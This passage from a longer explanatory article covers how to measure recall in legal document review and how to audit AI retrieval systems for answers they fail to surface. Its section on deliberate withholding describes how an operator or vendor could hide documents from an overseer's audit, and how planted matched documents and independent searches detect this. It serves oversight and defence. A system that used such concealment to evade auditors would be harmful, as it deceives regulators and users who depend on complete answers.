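In a working paper published in June 2026, the law firm Redgrave LLP found a gap of 36 points, as wide as the largest of these. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that the researchers used 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. A team of 24 people reviewed them with active-learning software of the kind described above, and the software's elusion test put recall at 100%. An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection, without knowing how the team had treated them, and marked 73 as relevant. The team had found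 64% of those.

The working paper, as ACEDS quotes it, explains that the two figures "are not contradictory; they answer different questions". The sample from the discard pile contained no relevant documents, so the software had probably sent nearly all the relevant documents to reviewers, who then rejected about a third of them. An elusion test can't detect these wrong rejections because it never samples documents that someone has read. The mistakes may also spread, since the software learns from each one.

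The study's second elusion figure shows how easily the term can mislead. *Results Are In*, a summary on the software company's website by Keeling, who co-wrote the study, gives the team's elusion rate as 3%. This rate covers everything the team and the software had treated as irrelevant, including documents that reviewers had read. Even 3% sounds low, but it amounted to roughly 1,200 missed documents. That was more than a third of the relevant documents, because only about 7% of the collection was relevant.

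The 64% is uncertain. With only 73 relevant documents in the sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 75%. The researchers also later showed the expert 151 documents that he had marked irrelevant and a generative AI tool had marked relevant, together with the tool's reasons. He changed ten of them to relevant. Depending on how many of those ten the team had found, its recall was between 57% and 69%. Cameron objects that nobody checked whether the AI had corrected the expert or merely persuaded him, or whether he would also have changed any of his "relevant" marks.

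Some of the shortfall may be ordinary disagreement about relevance. Grossman and Cormack cite an experiment by the information scientist Ellen Voorhees in which pairs of assessors judged the same documents. The two assessors agreed on only 42% to 49% of the documents that at least one of them considered relevant. Voorhees concluded that about 65% recall at 65% precision was a practical upper limit, because people agree with each other no better than that. By this standard, 64% recall might be close to the best a team can do. But the generative AI tool found 88% of the expert's relevant documents, so at least some of what the team missed could be found, although the tool flagged nearly twice as many documents as the team.

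None of these uncertainties makes the 100% figure reliable. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* that a recall estimate means little unless someone independent of the review judges the sample. In litigation, the same relevance decisions often train the software, determine when the review stops and serve as the standard for measuring its result.

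The sample also has to come from the entire collection. Many companies first filter their files by keyword and use review software only on what remains. A sample of the remaining files overstates recall because it leaves out every relevant document that the keywords missed. Testing a gate only on search results overstates recall in the same way. Recall should be measured across the entire collection and the whole effort, whatever technology the lawyers used, as *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues.

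### What courts have ordered

The sample sizes in the 5,000,000-document example come from the *Broiler Chicken* antitrust litigation, in which Grossman served as special master, an expert who assists the court, in January 2018. Her order required samples of 500, 500 and 2,000 documents from the same three groups.

A New Jersey court adopted that method in April 2025, in the *Insulin Pricing* litigation. The defendant had proposed an elusion sample alone. Magistrate Judge Singh was reluctant to impose the other side's choice of method, but worried that the defendant's proposal would lead to "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations". The order applied to "this limited record", so it did not rule out elusion tests in general.

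ACEDS reports a similar order in the *Uber* litigation over sexual assaults on passengers. That report is less certain, because it gives the docket number of *Insulin Pricing*, and Forrest advised plaintiffs' lawyers in both cases. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) cites an *Uber* order from March 2024 that required the parties to disclose recall and prevalence but set no minimum for either.

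Other courts have been more favourable to elusion tests, and there is no settled rule. Ahmadia and colleagues cite *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt* (2018), which described how an elusion test could help show that a production was adequate, and *Deal Genius v. O2COOL* (2023), which described the use of one.

Grossman has several roles in the case against elusion tests, but support for it also comes from outside that small group. The Redgrave study reached the same conclusion, though its main purpose was to test a generative AI product from Relativity, which also makes the active-learning software whose elusion test reported 100%. Ahmadia and four colleagues also recommend a single sample across the full collection when a review combines several methods, and three of the five work for Relativity.

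### Is it worth finding the rest?

A company can reasonably reply that the law does not require every document. Ahmadia and colleagues argue against any fixed recall target, because a patent case that depends on technical documents may justify more effort than a routine employment dispute. They point out that precision matters as well as recall. A review with 95% recall and 10% precision produces nine irrelevant documents for every relevant one.

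Ahmadia and colleagues mention a case in which processing 322,524 documents cost $791,700, or about $2.45 each. At that rate, a direct estimate at 1% prevalence (40,000 documents) would cost about $98,000. The stratified sample of 3,000 documents would cost about $7,400, in a review whose lawyers had already read a million. Proportionality is therefore a good argument against demanding precise estimates when relevant documents are rare, but a weak one for sampling only the discard pile, since the *Broiler Chicken* plan adds just 1,000 documents to an elusion sample of 2,000.

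Another objection is that a search can miss documents without missing information. Roitblat (2020), in *Is there something I'm missing?*, tested this with 1,676 short social-media posts that other researchers had labelled as microaggressions, remarks that express prejudice against a minority. Roitblat used a statistical method to sort the posts into 100 topics by the words they shared, then trained a classifier to find the posts. It found 1,358 of them (81%), which covered all 100 topics, so the 318 it missed added no new topics. A second classifier, trained differently, gave the same result.

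Roitblat concludes that the purpose of discovery is to obtain information, and that recall of about 80% may be enough for it. This is hard to dispute for topics that recur throughout a collection. If a search misses 19% of posts at random, the probability that it misses every post on a topic is 0.19 raised to the number of posts. That probability is practically zero for a topic of average size, with 17 posts, but 0.7% for a topic with three posts and 19% for a fact that appears in only one.

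The test could not detect the loss of such a fact, because a topic in this sense is a pattern of words shared by several posts. An email in which a manager admits to hiding a defect may use much the same words as a hundred routine emails about that product. The method would assign them all to one topic and count that topic as covered, even if the search missed the manager's email. Real searches also don't miss documents at random. In the STAIRS study, the people involved in an accident avoided the word "accident", so the searches tended to miss one side's account of it.

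One missed document therefore matters when it contains something that the others don't and that would change a decision. Keeling notes that a single document can "alter a deposition outline, reshape a timeline, or expose a risk". Many questions people ask a document system also depend on a single document. If the only rule on receipts from trips abroad is one sentence in the travel policy, a search that misses that policy can't answer an employee's question about those receipts, even if it finds 99% of the company's documents on expenses.

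A recall figure doesn't show how important the missed documents are, because it counts every relevant document equally. Sampling can show this if the reviewer also records the importance of each missed document in the sample. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a 2023 order in *BCBSM v. Walgreen* that took a similar approach, using a worksheet to estimate both the number and the materiality of the documents a review had missed. Ten missed copies of a newsletter and one missed confession would then lead to different decisions about whether to keep searching. But if only one document matters, a sample is unlikely to include it.

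### Knowing when to stop

An elusion test comes after the review, but it would be more useful to know during the review when recall has reached its target. A natural approach is to set aside a random sample of relevant documents at the start, check after each batch what share of them the review has found, and stop as soon as that share reaches the target.

A common rule is to stop a review as soon as the recall estimated from a random sample reaches the target. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, show that this rule stops too early on average. Suppose the target is 50% and the sample has ten relevant documents, so the review stops when it finds the fifth. If all the relevant documents are listed in the order the review would find them, the ten sampled ones fall at random positions and divide the list into eleven gaps of equal average length.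 The fifth is therefore 5/11 of the way through the list on average, so recall averages about 45% when the review stops. This happens because the rule checks the estimate repeatedly and stops the first time it reaches the target, which is sometimes due to luck.

Cormack and Grossman had already found a way to give a valid guarantee. Their "target method", which Cormack and Grossman describe in *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review* (2016), also starts with ten random relevant documents. The review proceeds without any knowledge of which ten they are and continues until it has found them all. Recall is then at least 70% with a probability of at least 95%. To see why, suppose the review stops with less than 70% of the relevant documents. All ten hidden documents must have been among that first 70%, and the probability of that is at most

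0.7^10 ≈ 0.028,

or 2.8%. This works for any search method, provided that the hidden documents do not influence it.

Finding the ten documents takes about 10/ρ random documents, or 1,000 at a prevalence of 1%. Continuing the review until it finds the last of the ten adds even more work. By the same reasoning about gaps, the review finds that last document at an average recall of 10/11, or 91%, well above the 70% that the lawyers wanted.

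Lewis and colleagues generalise the method to samples of any size, and the effect of a larger sample is easy to calculate. Both of these rules guarantee at least 70% recall with 95% confidence:

| Hidden relevant documents | Stop after finding | Average recall at that point | Random documents to read first, at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 91% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 78 | 77% | 10,000 |

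The second rule requires reading 9,000 more documents at the start. But in a collection of 5,000,000 with 50,000 relevant documents, a review under the first rule continues until it has found about 7,000 more relevant documents than one under the second. The last relevant documents are usually the hardest to find, and reviewers must read many irrelevant ones for each. Lewis and colleagues found, in theory and in experiments, that a larger sample reduced the total cost in almost all cases. They treat recall above the target as waste, which it is for the company paying for the review, but the side waiting for the documents might prefer the first rule.

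When relevant documents are very rare, finding even ten can take too much reading. Cormack and Grossman propose the "knee method" for these cases, which needs no random sample. It plots the number of relevant documents found against the number read, and stops after the curve bends and flattens. In tests on 555 search topics, it was about as reliable as the target method and took much less effort. But it has no mathematical guarantee, and the curve can also flatten because the software has found all the relevant documents of one kind but hasn't yet discovered another kind.

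Even the guaranteed rules depend on what counts as "found". Lewis and colleagues count a document as found once someone has read it. By that definition, the Redgrave team's recall really was close to 100%, since the software had shown reviewers nearly every relevant document. Researchers have disagreed about the definition, and Lewis, Gray and colleagues (2023), in *Defining Effectiveness in One-Phase Technology-Assisted Review*, attribute the field's many conflicting recall formulas, including some that give logically impossible results, to that disagreement.

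For the side receiving the documents, a hidden document should count as found only when a reviewer marks it relevant. But under the rule that requires all ten to be found, a single wrong rejection would then force the review to continue to the end of the collection. The rule with 100 hidden documents allows 22 such mistakes. A team that recognises only 64% of the relevant documents it reads would make about 36, so further searching would never let it stop.

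## How can an overseer find out what a deployed system failed to surface?

A company's document system may receive 1,000 new questions a day, each with its own set of relevant documents. Roberts and colleagues consider it infeasible for every hospital to run a full evaluation with pooled relevance judgments each time it adopts an AI tool, so they recommend a mix of human and automated checks. An overseer, such as an internal auditor, a regulator or a customer, can build this mix around a random sample.

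In the earlier example, the system answered 700 questions in a day and abstained on 300. The overseer wants to know how many of the 300 unanswered questions had an answer in the collection, and how many of the 700 answers lacked a material fact.

### A log that an auditor can use

For each question, the log should record the original wording, any reworded queries sent to the index, the ID and score of every chunk the search returned (including those the gate rejected), the threshold, the chunks that reached the language model, and the outcome. Without the rejected chunks, an overseer cannot tell whether the gate dropped a document or the search never returned it.

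The log also needs to record the version of the collection and the user's access rights. If the system abstains from a travel question on Monday and the company adds a travel policy on Tuesday, an auditor who searches on Friday will find an answer that was not available to the system. If the only answer is in board minutes that the user was not allowed to read, the system was right to withhold it. *Re:CAP* (Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends running audit searches with the original user's permissions.

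The study of commercial products, *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, recorded every request and grading decision in files that software could add to but not alter, and a separate script recomputed the scores from those files. After the experiment, the logs showed that one product had never received the instruction to decline. An earlier trial run had exposed a broken classifier for sorting replies into answers and abstentions, which would have caused every abstention to be scored as a wrong answer. An auditor should therefore check some of the log's outcome labels by hand before sampling from them.

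### Searching again for a sample of abstentions

The auditor draws 60 of the 300 abstentions at random and searches for an answer to each question more thoroughly than the system did. She might combine a keyword search with a vector search that uses a different embedding model, reword the question several ways, and ask somebody who knows the finance manuals. When she finds a passage, she checks that it answers the question and that it was in the collection on the day the system abstained.

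Suppose she finds answers for 12 of the 60, or 20%. This suggests that about 60 of the day's 300 questions had answers. The 95% interval runs from about 12% to 32%, or 35 to 95 questions. Halving its width would take roughly four times as many questions, which she could collect over several days.

She can then use the log to sort the 12 by cause. Perhaps the search never returned the right document in seven cases, the gate rejected it in three, and the model received it but abstained in two. Loosening the gate's threshold could recover at most three of the 12.

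The estimate of 60 is best read as a lower bound, because the auditor's search can miss documents too. If it finds only three quarters of the answers that exist, the true figure is nearer 60/0.75, or 80. The interval of 35 to 95 doesn't allow for this, since it covers only the luck of the draw. (Counting a passage that does not really answer the question would push the estimate up instead, so a person should read each one.)

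She can estimate how many answers she missed by having part of the sample searched more thoroughly. Suppose a records specialist spends an hour on each of 16 questions, chosen at random from the 48 for which she found nothing, and finds two more answers. That suggests she missed six among the 48. Added to the 12 she found, that makes 18 of 60, or 90 of the day's 300. Two answers are too few for a precise correction, and the specialist will have missed some as well.

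### Automating the second search

Joshi and colleagues at JPMorgan Chase automated the search for missing documents because specialists' time is expensive. Their example is an assistant asked about a central bank's latest announcement. It uses the policy statement and the main news story but misses the new economic projections, the press conference and the recorded dissents, which are all in the collection.

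The Re:CAP tool first lists the topics covered by the system's answer and the documents behind it. A language model then writes five questions about relevant topics that seem to be missing. Each question must contain a name, number or date from the original question or answer, which keeps it on the subject. The system's own search engine retrieves up to 50 documents for each question, and a language model judges whether each new document adds a topic. The process repeats up to three times and normally stops early if a round adds nothing, but Re:CAP runs at least two rounds if the system had abstained.

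On 100 MuSiQue questions, Re:CAP found 90.1% of the needed passages while looking at about 238 documents per question. The top 500 results for the original question contained only 77.2%. Joshi and colleagues also collected 123 documents that Re:CAP had found but three ordinary searches, each 500 results deep, had missed. Annotators who did not know how the documents had been labelled judged that 79% of them added something the original answer lacked.

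In two live systems at the bank, the median costs were $1.68 and $1.79 per question. At those prices, auditing 60 abstentions would cost a little over $100, and running the tool on all 300 would cost more than $500 a day. Joshi and colleagues intend the tool for periodic samples.

A person still has to read the tool's output and decide which missing topics matter. The tool found gaps for nearly every question in the live systems, so a gap alone doesn't signal a problem. It also treats several instances of the same kind of thing as one topic, so it could count the user's clothes as covered when a system retrieved the memory of the blazer but missed those of the boots, as in the earlier example.

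### Can a language model grade a search?

Using a language model as the judge raises the earlier objection that retrieval and evaluation are the same problem. Soboroff makes this objection in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024), and *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) quotes a similar view that a model's judgments may be "a strong ranking method, rather than a valid evaluation metric". If the judge and the search engine use similar models, the judge may overlook the same documents, and the system will then score highly because the two agree.

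Direct comparisons with human assessors have not settled how reliable models are as assessors. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites one study in which models agreed closely with trained assessors and generally did better than crowdworkers, but it also cites several researchers who have serious doubts.

For an audit, the objection is strongest when the model finds nothing, because the auditor then has to rely on the model's judgement. If the model points to a passage about receipts, a person can read it and confirm the omission. The grader can also be stronger than the system it checks, because a company can more easily afford hundreds of model calls per question for 60 questions than for 1,000. Soboroff thought cost was the reason nobody used such models as search engines in 2024, and expected engineering to remove that obstacle.

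Joshi and colleagues' results suggest that their tool's main weakness came before the judging step. On the benchmarks where each question needs only a few documents, 95% of the documents that Re:CAP failed to recover had never reached the judge, so a more careful judge would have recovered few of them. Since the tool sends its questions to the same search engine it is auditing, an auditor would probably gain more by adding a different engine and having a person run separate searches on some of the questions where the tool found nothing.

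### Facts missing from answers

The 700 answered questions need their own sample. Roberts and colleagues describe a method based on "nuggets", the separate facts that a perfect answer would contain. For a question about receipts, these might be the seven-year period and the rule on sending foreign receipts to the tax department. An assessor lists these facts, then checks which ones appear in the answer. She should search the collection and write the list before reading the answer, so that a fluent reply does not shape her idea of what is complete.

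Suppose that 7 of 70 sampled answers, or 10%, lack a material fact. At that rate, an estimated 70 of the day's 700 answers are incomplete, with a 95% interval from about 35 to 135. In this example, more people receive an incomplete answer than a false abstention, although the log records all 700 answers as successes.

Checking an answer takes longer than checking an abstention, because the auditor can't stop as soon as she finds one good passage. She has to keep looking for facts that she doesn't yet know about, and her total is again a lower bound. If she has little time, she could sample more heavily from questions where an omission would do the most harm, such as those about contracts or safety, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

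### Planting and deleting documents

An auditor can avoid some of this searching by creating cases where she already knows the answer. She adds documents containing known facts to a copy of the collection, then asks the system about those facts. The share it fails to find is an estimate of its miss rate. She can also take questions that the system answers correctly, delete the supporting documents and ask again. If the system still answers, it is not relying on its documents.

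Deleting a fact takes care, because other copies may remain. The choice of questions matters too. Chandradevan and colleagues used only questions whose supporting passages the search could find before the deletion. That is sensible for testing refusals, but the test cannot measure misses, because it leaves out every document the search had trouble finding.

Editing a document is a harder test than deleting it. The susceptibility to planted answers that Setiawan found, described earlier, appeared in all 30 combinations of model, benchmark and instructions. An auditor who only deletes documents would therefore overrate a system whose collection includes outdated manuals.

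Planted documents also tend to make the search look better than it is. Someone who writes both the document and the question will probably use the same words in each and put the fact in a clean sentence instead of a scanned table. Joshi and colleagues ran a related test by removing needed passages from the first set of results, and Re:CAP found between 98% and 100% of them again. But the search engine had already found those passages once, and the rate could be far lower for documents it had never found.

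The size of the test collection also matters. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) tested how highly the right passage ranked for each of 143 questions as the number of other passages grew. The right passage came first for 69% of the questions when there were ten passages in total, but for only 27% when there were 2,489. In the larger set, it was in the top ten for 55%. An overseer who plants a test document should therefore put it in a copy of the full collection. A colleague who hasn't seen the document's wording should write the question.

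The auditor can also test real documents that the system seems to neglect. Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, propose measuring

chunk coverage = chunks retrieved at least once ÷ all chunks in the collection.

An auditor can calculate coverage, the share of chunks retrieved so far, from the log alone. If every question has retrieved the same three chunks out of 100, coverage is 3%, however good the answers were. A language model can then write questions about the chunks that have never appeared, and the auditor checks whether the system retrieves those chunks. In clinical and financial collections, this approach reached half of the attainable coverage 1.7 times as fast as choosing questions at random, and it exposed distinct retrieval faults sooner.

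Low coverage does not prove that the system has missed anything. Some chunks are page headers or legal boilerplate, and users may never have asked about the others. When a model generates a question from a chunk, it may reuse the chunk's wording, which makes the chunk easier to retrieve. The miss rate on these questions is therefore probably lower than the miss rate on users' questions.

### Estimating the total from two searches

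The overlap between two searches gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Biologists call this method capture-recapture, and Petersen used it in 1896 to estimate the number of fish entering a Danish fjord. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, apply it to literature searches.

Suppose a keyword search finds 80 relevant documents on a subject, a vector search finds 60, and 48 are on both lists. The keyword search found 48 of the vector search's 60, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all the relevant documents, the total must be 100. In general,

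total ≈ (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both.

The two searches together found 92 different documents (80 + 60 − 48), so about eight are missing. Webster and Kemp's refined formula gives about nine, with a standard deviation of about four.

The calculation assumes that the searches are independent and that all relevant documents are equally easy to find. Two searches of the same collection rarely meet these conditions. If they use the same chunks, both may miss a table row that has lost its heading. In the STAIRS collection, both would probably have missed the papers that called trap correction the "Roman circle method". Suppose the searches tend to miss the same documents, which raises the overlap to 55 while the true total is still 100. The estimate falls to 80 × 60/55, or 87, and the keyword search's recall appears to be 55/60, or 92%, when it is really 80%. The standard deviation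 shrinks to about two, so it does not reveal the error.

Estimates based on overlap can be far too low when the systems being compared tend to find the same items. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) recounts how two researchers estimated the size of the web in 1998 from the overlap between six search engines. They warned that their figure was a lower bound because the engines tended to find the same pages. A 2004 reanalysis, which allowed for some pages being easier to find than others, put the total at about two and a half times the original estimate.

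A third search helps show whether the first two depend on each other. A review of French health records, *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, recommends at least three sources for this reason. The doctors who code a hospital diagnosis often also report the case to a disease register, so a case in one source is more likely to be in the other. Only one study in the review used three databases.

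Both searches must also cover the whole collection. In one of Webster and Kemp's examples, two reviewers working on a medical review found 177 and 265 relevant papers, with 171 in common, which suggests that both missed only about four others. But they were reading the same 8,000 or so results from an electronic search, so the estimate excludes any relevant papers that the search failed to return.

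When each question has only one answer, the auditor can count questions instead of documents. Suppose a keyword search found 10 of the 12 known answers in her sample of abstentions and a finance specialist found 9, with 7 in common. The formula gives 10 × 9 / 7, or about 13 answerable questions in the sample, which scales to about 64 of the day's 300 abstentions. This estimate is also too low if the two searches tend to miss the same answers.

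### Following references and gaps

Documents often mention other documents, so an auditor can use these references to find material that no search has returned. The ACEDS article on elusion tests lists several signs of missing documents for lawyers who suspect that the other side's production is incomplete. An email may say "see attached" or "per my earlier memo" when the attachment or memo is missing. One employee's messages may stop for three months, or be far fewer than those of colleagues in similar jobs. Regulatory filings and other public records may include a report that should also be in the company's files.

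An auditor can list every document that the retrieved ones refer to, remove those the system has retrieved at least once, and look up the rest in the collection by title or file name. If a document is there, the auditor asks the system a question that depends on it. If it isn't, the omission comes from a gap in the collection, not a retrieval failure.

These finds can't give a miss rate, because they aren't a random sample. They are most useful for checking the blind spots that two searches share, and a list compiled this way can serve as the third source in a capture-recapture estimate. The work can be slow, as the STAIRS researchers learned. In the ACEDS article, Forrest expects AI to make it affordable for small legal teams but reports no test of this.

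### Accidents and deliberate withholding

Most of the omissions so far were accidents caused by wording, chunking or ranking. But a company that answers a regulator's questions through its own document system may have a reason to hide something, and a vendor has a reason to do well in an audit. In those cases, the overseer has to control any part of the audit that the company or vendor could use to hide an omission.

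The overseer should choose the 60 abstentions herself, because an operator can pick questions that the collection plainly cannot answer. For the second search, she needs her own search software and a copy of the source files from before the audit was announced, because a search of the operator's index cannot find documents the operator never indexed. She should also keep planted documents secret and change them between audits, so that nobody can tune the system to find them.

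Grading needs similar protection. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* comes from researchers at one of the vendors it tested. Usage limits left 815 of its 11,080 gradings without a full panel of three judges. When the researchers later obtained the missing votes, 12 grades changed, ten of them in favour of their employer's product. The changes made little difference, and the researchers had fixed the procedure in advance and disclosed the result. Readers would have had less reason to trust the correction if the researchers had chosen the procedure after seeing the scores.

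Random sampling works well for finding common accidents but not rare concealment. Suppose an operator hides a document that is relevant to only one of the 9,000 questions on which the system abstained in a month. A random sample of 60 abstentions has a 0.7% chance of including that question. An overseer who suspects concealment should ask directly about the sensitive subject and investigate related leads.

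She could also plant pairs of documents that are alike in length, format and wording, except that only one of each pair would embarrass the operator. An honest search should find both kinds about equally often. If the system finds 45 of the 50 harmless documents but only 30 of the 50 embarrassing ones, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The documents need to be matched because an honest search can also miss one side's documents, as happened in the STAIRS case. Even a clear difference does not prove intent, since a content filter installed for another purpose could have the same effect.

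### Setting the threshold by recall

If the audit shows that the gate rejects too many useful passages, the operator can choose the threshold to meet a recall target. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, provide a general method. The operator collects *n* sample questions and labels the relevant passages for each. For every possible cutoff, she calculates the share of each question's relevant passages that the gate would drop, and averages these shares. She then chooses the strictest cutoff for which

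(n × average share dropped + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ target.

The added 1 is the worst possible loss on the next, unseen question, where the gate drops all of its relevant passages. With 99 questions and a target of 10%, the average loss in the sample can be at most 9.1%. The method then guarantees that the expected loss on the next question is at most 10%, provided that this question is exchangeable with the sample, meaning roughly that it comes from the same mix of questions. In a test on marking the pixels of intestinal polyps in medical images, the method missed 9.9% of polyp pixels on average, against a target of 10%.

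*Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies a closely related method to retrieved passages. A hand-picked similarity threshold can have unpredictable effects. In the paper's tests, a threshold of 0.50 kept 76% of the relevant passages on average, and one of 0.60 kept only 43%. The paper's own thresholds met every target for the share of relevant passages kept, from 60% to 95%. At the 90% target, the version based on similarity scores still removed 35% of the retrieved text, and answer quality rose slightly.

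The guarantee applies only to passages that the search returned, so it doesn't account for relevant passages the search missed. It is also an average, so a gate can meet a 90% target by keeping almost everything for common questions while losing half of the relevant passages for rare ones. The guarantee can fail altogether when people start asking about a new subject. It also depends on which passages were labeled relevant. Chakraborty and colleagues had a language model label the passages, and people reviewed a tenth of them.

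*Two-stage Risk Control with Application to Ranked Retrieval* (Xu, Ying and colleagues, 2024) sets separate limits on the losses from retrieval and from ranking. But its first stage selects from a list of candidates that already have relevance labels, so the guarantee doesn't cover documents outside that list.

A guarantee against false statements can encourage omissions. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) examines filters that remove doubtful claims from an answer until the rest meets an accuracy target. An empty answer contains no false claims, so the paper also measures how often any text is left and whether it is enough to answer the question. It finds the filters fragile when the questions change or the retrieved text includes distracting passages.

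### A second search, and a more accurate message

A recall target for the gate doesn't help with the seven questions in the sample whose documents the search never returned. For those, the system could search again before abstaining. A keyword query after a failed vector search costs almost nothing, and a search as thorough as Re:CAP's costs under $2.

The larger drawback may be more wrong answers. As described earlier, extra rounds of searching made models less likely to abstain when they should. Thakur and colleagues found a similar effect when they improved a single search. When they added both query rewriting and a reranker, all 12 models they tested abstained correctly less often.

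If the second search also fails, the reply should be true whether the index lacks the information or the search missed it. The explanatory refusal in Chandradevan and colleagues' experiment suggested that the index might lack the information. That was apt for deleted documents, but after a retrieval miss it points the user towards the wrong conclusion. A better message would be, for example: "I searched 4,200 finance documents, updated to 1 March, and found no passage that answers this. The search may have missed one. You can try other words or ask the finance team." It could also include the audit's result, that about one in five such replies last month was wrong.

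| Change | What it can recover | Main cost | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold set by a recall target | Passages that the gate rejects (3 of the 12 sampled misses) | Labelled questions, which need renewing as the collection changes, and more weak passages for the model | Documents that the search never returned |
| Second search before abstaining | Some documents that the first search missed | From almost nothing to about $2 per abstention, and some extra wrong answers | Blind spots that both searches share |
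| Message that states what was searched | Answers that users then find for themselves | Users' time, much of it spent on true absences | Answers that lack a fact |

The message is the cheapest of the three to build, but it leaves users to find out whether an answer exists. If all 300 people who got no answer each day asked the finance team, at €5 per question, the company would spend €1,500 a day. If the estimate of 60 missed answers is right, 240 of those people would learn that there was nothing to find. A second search that recovered half of the missed answers would give 30 people what they needed and leave 270 to decide whether to ask.
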